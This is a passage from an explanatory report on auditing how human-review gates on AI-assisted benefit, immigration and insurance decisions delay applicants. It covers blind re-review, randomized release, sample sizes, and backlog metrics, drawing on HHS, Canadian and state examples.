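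The Office of Inspector General at the health department (HHS) avoided these problems by choosing refusals at random. For its report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), experts examined 247 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and estimated that 13.3 percent of such refusals were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. This figure includes refusals that nobody appealed. Within three months, the insurers had reversed only about a fifth of these mistaken refusals, although they reversed every one in the sample that someone appealed.

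The insurers' trade association called the report misleading because plans had approved 95 percent of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). Of the 5 percent refused, 13 percent met the rules, which is less than 1 percent of all requests. But the inspector general calculated that, at the rate of that one week, the 15 insurers would have refused about 85,000 such requests in a year.

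The appeal figures and the 13 percent don't measure delay. A patient whose plan took 12 days to approve a valid request appears in neither. To find such patients, auditors have to sample the cases a gate held, including those that ended in approval.

### Reviewing held cases again

In the simplest audit, auditors take a random sample of the cases the gate held in a month, including those still open and those that applicants withdrew. They remove the AI system's proposal, its risk estimate and the first reviewer's decision from each file. Two experienced officials then decide each case separately, and a third settles any disagreement. If the final decision matches the AI system's proposal, the hold was a false block.

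Hiding the earlier decisions from reviewers guards against automation bias. The inspector general's experts could see the insurers' reasons for refusing, which were in the files. Also, a refusal usually stood if the first physician thought the care unnecessary, but if that physician thought it necessary, a panel of three had to agree. Both practices may have made the 13 percent figure too low.

Suppose an agency held 2,000 proposed grants in a month, and blind reviewers find that 1,600 were correct. If those applicants waited an average of 15 days, they waited 24,000 days in total. If the original reviewers caught 300 of the 400 errors, applicants with valid claims waited a combined 80 days for each error caught. If each day of waiting does $10 of harm, that is $800 of harm per error caught, before counting the reviewers' time. If a wrong grant does $600 of harm, the gate did more harm than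 it prevented.

That average could hide a gate that works well for the riskiest cases and badly for those just above the threshold. Auditors should therefore sample extra cases from just above the threshold and report the results for them separately.

Auditors should call some of the applicants, because a file may be wrong or incomplete. Michigan's agency discovered this when it reached some of the people it had accused.

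Auditors can also plant test cases whose answers they already know. Ho and colleagues describe how the US tax agency, the IRS, uses test calls to check its telephone help line. In 2023 it reported that 90.4 percent of its answers to tax law questions were correct. Decades earlier, the IRS had tried software that guided staff through a caller's problem, and early results suggested a 21 percent improvement in accuracy. Federal auditors objected that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. Planted files could similarly reveal whether reviewers at a gate approve files without reading them. But each planted file takes reviewers' time away from real applicants, so an agency should use only a few.

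### Releasing some cases at random

Blind review can show how many people waited needlessly, but not how the wait affected them. To measure that, an agency could take the claims just above the threshold, pay a random half immediately and check them afterwards, and hold the other half as usual. Chance alone would decide who waited, so if more people in the held group fell behind on rent or gave up, the wait would be the likely reason. Similar comparisons were possible in the Rotterdam and US disability studies only because the offices happened to assign cases more or less at random.

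Such a trial should cover only approvals, because releasing refusals without review would expose people to the harm that the review is meant to prevent. It should also exclude approvals whose effects nobody can undo, such as a permit to fill a wetland. The agency should confirm each applicant's identity before paying. Because the agency chose to take the risk, it shouldn't bill honest people for money they received by mistake.

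The held group is harder to justify, because the agency would be leaving some people without money partly to learn from the comparison. Its members wait no longer than they would have without the trial, though, and if there are too few reviewers, somebody has to wait anyway. The agency should decide in advance how many cases it needs and what result would end the trial early. The law may also restrict the trial. US staffing rules for unemployment benefits, for instance, might limit a state to testing provisional payments instead of final awards.

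Releasing cases also shortens the queue for everyone else. At the invented agency, where the gate holds 120 cases a day and reviewers can clear 100, releasing 20 a day would stop the queue growing. The held group would then wait less too, so comparing the groups would understate how much the releases helped. Auditors should therefore also compare both groups with applicants from before the trial. If the same reviewers had to check every released case later, they would have as much work as before, so they should check only a sample.

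### Checking the cases that passed

An agency could eliminate false blocks by letting everything through. The audit therefore also needs a random sample of passed cases, much like the sample of case files that US states reopen to measure payment errors in food aid. The number of cases needed depends on the expected error rate $p$ and the acceptable margin of error $m$. At 95 percent confidence, it is

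$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

If the agency expects an error rate of about 5 percent and wants to know it to within two percentage points, it needs

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 460 \text{ cases.}$$

Halving the margin of error from two points to one takes four times as many files. With 247 cases, the inspector general could say only that the share of mistaken refusals was probably between 8.9 and 19.3 percent. Measuring a rate of 13 percent to within two points would have taken about 1,100 cases. An agency that wants a separate figure for each of five language groups, at the precision of the first example, needs about 2,300 files in total.

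Having two officials read each of the 460 files would take 920 reviews, or more than nine days' work for the invented agency's whole team. Spread over a year, the audit would add almost four reviews a day. When the gate already sends the team 95 cases a day, this would raise the mean wait from an hour and a half to about six hours. To avoid this, the agency can use separate staff for the audit, or have reviewers open audit files only when no applicant is waiting.

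A random sample can also expose a fault that affects many cases. One insurer in the inspector general's audit was supposed to send certain providers' bills to staff for a manual check, but a programming error let the system process them without one. The insurer found the error when the inspector general asked for the file on a $108 claim. The same error may have affected 163 other claims.

### Trying a looser threshold on paper

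An agency can test a looser threshold without releasing any held cases. Suppose the gate at the invented agency holds every case with a risk above 8 percent, while the computer also records which cases a threshold of 10 percent would have held. The difference is 25 cases a day, or 1,500 in 60 working days. If 9 percent of these are wrong, the stricter gate held 135 errors that the looser one would have let through. If each error does $600 of harm, reviewers could prevent at most $81,000 of harm by catching them all. Over the same 60 days, people with valid claims spent about 30,000 working days in the backlog. At $10 a day, that delay did $300,000 of harm, nearly all of which the looser threshold would have avoided.

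This test takes little work, but the error count depends on reviewers who have seen the AI system's proposal. The auditors also have to estimate how much shorter the queue would have been. A test on paper can't show how people would respond to the new threshold, for instance if fraudsters learned which claims now go straight through.

An agency can run a similar test before it launches a gate. In GovInsider, Roney Lima do Nascimento suggests a 30-day trial on old cases or copies of live ones, to compare how many cases the system would send to people with how many those people can handle. At the invented agency, such a trial would have shown that 120 cases a day were too many.

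### Which waits to publish

An audit should measure the wait from when someone applies to when the money or the approval arrives. In a letter about Medicare's AI pilot, which the Office of Rep. DelBene published, House Democrats asked for the average, median and percentiles of the whole wait and of each step.

An agency should also report held cases separately, so that immediate decisions don't hide them, and it should report more than the median. US health plans had a median response time of about one day for non-urgent requests in 2025, well within the legal limit of 14 days for Medicare Advantage. But half of the requests took longer, and plans don't have to publish how much longer.

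| Measure, for held cases | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Median and 90th percentile wait | The typical wait, and the wait that one person in ten exceeds | Leaves out people still waiting, if it covers only closed cases |
| Age of open cases, including the oldest | Whether staff are leaving some files behind | The average can rise while the backlog shrinks |
| Withdrawals and applicants who stop replying | How many people may have given up | Some found work or did not qualify |
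| Reversals by reviewers | How often a hold leads to a different decision | Low if reviewers simply accept what the AI system proposes |

The agency should be able to break down all of these figures by group and by language, where the law allows it to collect that information. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a 2026 report by the HHS Office of Inspector General on care in skilled nursing facilities, shows why this is needed. Plans refused 40 percent of requests for nursing home residents but only 11 percent of those for other patients.

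A gap like that may have a good explanation, and the reversal rate can help find it. Suppose reviewers change the decision on 20 percent of held claims in English but only 5 percent of those in Spanish. The gate is then probably holding too many sound claims from Spanish speakers, perhaps because the AI system is less confident when it reads their documents.

### How closed cases hide a backlog

Suppose an office receives 100 held cases a month, decides the 80 simplest within the month and never opens the other 20. The average wait for closed cases stays below a month. After a year, 240 people are still waiting, and they have waited about six months on average.

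Similarly, the average processing time for family applications at Canada's immigration department fell from 13 months to 10 between January and December 2022. Yet *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2023) found that in the family program for spouses and partners already living in Canada, the average age of backlogged files rose from 27 to 47 months. A file ages only 12 months in a year, so the 20-month increase means staff were finishing newer files first. They decided more than 21,000 family applications within six months of receiving them, while at least 25,000 older ones stayed in the queue.

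The backlog in the spouses' program shrank from about 21,000 files to 12,000. But the department based the wait times it gave new applicants only on files it had finished in the previous six months, which left out everyone still in the queue. A better method is to follow everyone who applied in a given month and publish the share who had a decision after 30, 60 and 90 days. This counts people still waiting as undecided.

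An average over closed cases can also make good work look bad, because it jumps when an office decides its oldest files. A manager judged on that average has a reason to leave those files alone. Some old files may have no one working on them. In a check of nearly 6,000 applications, the auditors found 57 that the department had assigned to the codes of former employees, which delayed them by four to 22 months. A weekly list of the oldest open cases would probably have revealed most of these.

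### The closest audit to one of an AI gate

No published audit seems to have isolated the delay that a gate on AI decisions causes. The Canadian audit comes close. From April 2021, an automated tool approved the eligibility of some spouses and partners and sent the rest to an officer, and the audit compared the two groups' waits. However, the tool applied set criteria and may not have used AI. Officers still checked every applicant for other matters, such as criminal records, and made every final decision.

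The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that applications the tool passed took 7.7 months on average, while those it sent to an officer took 9.5. Of those sent to an officer, 49 percent were still unfinished, compared with 33 percent of the others. If the averages cover only finished files, the real gap is probably larger than 1.8 months. Almost all applications from Haitian citizens went to an officer.

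This gap differs from the delay the gate caused, because without the tool an officer would have assessed every file, and the files that failed the automatic test may have been harder to decide. The Government of Canada argues that such tools save time on routine applications, so officers can reach the others sooner. That may be true, but the department never checked whether waits had fallen for everyone. A comparison with waits for similar files from before April 2021 would have helped to show whether they had.

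To meet its obligations, the department had the tool peer-reviewed, assessed its effects on different groups and planned checks that its answers matched an officer's. It concluded that the tool would not seriously disadvantage anyone as long as the department moved enough staff to the manual files to keep waits roughly equal, but it then didn't move them. The auditors reported this in October 2023, two and a half years after the launch, and recommended that the department look for unequal waits and put enough staff on the manual files to reduce them.

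### Who can audit a gate

Audit offices and inspectors general can demand an agency's records, but they can't make the agency follow their advice. In the 2026 report *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, the HHS Office of Inspector General asked the Medicare agency, CMS, to regularly collect data on each authorization request, including the type of service and the contractor involved. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation is still open. CMS can fine health plans and examines samples of their refusals, but as of the 2022 audit it did not calculate how many were wrong.

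Since 2026, health plans in several US programs have had to publish figures every year, including the shares of requests they approve and refuse, the share of appeals that succeed, and their average and median response times. The rules don't require a breakdown by service or the counts behind each percentage. KFF notes that a plan reporting a success rate of zero on appeals may have rejected them all or received none. In July 2026, CMS told plans that it expects them to include those counts, and a proposed rule would make this compulsory.

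None of these figures isolates the wait for a human reviewer. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or refused using technology such as AI. Those counts would help, but they wouldn't show how long anyone waited.

Some governments, including those of Britain and the Netherlands, keep public registers of the algorithms their agencies use. An entry usually describes what a system is for, what data it uses and what part people play in its decisions. Outsiders can sometimes learn from this that a gate exists, but waiting times are not a standard part of an entry. Adding the threshold, the number of reviewers and the current wait would make the registers much more useful for auditing delay, although publishing an exact threshold for fraud could help people evade it.

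Courts can force an agency to act, but only after someone sues. In Missouri, applicants for food aid lost benefits for missing interviews that the understaffed agency had made almost impossible to get. A federal court ordered monitoring of the agency's performance, including how quickly it answered calls and offered interviews. Ho and colleagues contrast this with Michigan, where the agency was also overwhelmed but had automated its decisions. Both agencies were sued for treating people unfairly.

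### When to change the threshold

Before the launch, an agency should decide which results would make it change the threshold and who would have to act on them. The most direct test uses the threshold formula, which gives a break-even risk of 27 percent for a grant with a 15-day wait and the earlier figures. If blind review finds that only 9 percent of the grants just above the threshold were wrong, the gate is holding too many and the agency should raise the threshold. If more than 27 percent of the grants just below the threshold were wrong, the agency should lower it.

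Small samples can cause false alarms. If the true error rate is 10 percent and auditors check 100 files, they will often find anywhere from 4 to 16 errors by chance. The agency should therefore act only when the whole margin of error lies on one side of the break-even rate.

An agency that tracks waits only for closed cases will notice a growing queue late, because each person's wait isn't counted until it ends. It can notice sooner by checking whether the gate has held more cases than reviewers finished for two weeks in a row. At the invented agency, 200 extra files would have been waiting by then, compared with 1,200 after 60 days.

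Nascimento also proposes a maximum age for held cases. When a case reached it, the agency would add staff, change the threshold or pause the automation. A pause could make delays much worse, since at the invented agency it would send all 1,000 daily applications to reviewers who can clear only 100. It would be better to raise the threshold for grants and start provisional payments, while reviewing refusals as strictly as before. Like any deadline, a maximum age may also lead to hasty refusals, so auditors should check a sample of refusals.

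A new AI model, application form or eligibility rule can change how many cases the gate holds, so the gate should be tested on paper again before the change goes live.

Two US states have used approval figures to decide where insurers may require authorization, though not for AI in particular. In 2025, Massachusetts made insurers submit detailed data by type of service. It then stopped them from requiring authorization for many services, including some with many requests and high approval rates, such as physical therapy. Iowa passed a law the same year that makes reviewers drop the requirement for services that meet certain criteria.

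A high approval rate is a good reason to suspect that a review is unnecessary, but the review may have been discouraging bad requests that will appear once it ends. After loosening a gate, an agency should keep checking a sample of the cases it now lets through, and tighten the gate again if the error rate rises above the break-even level.
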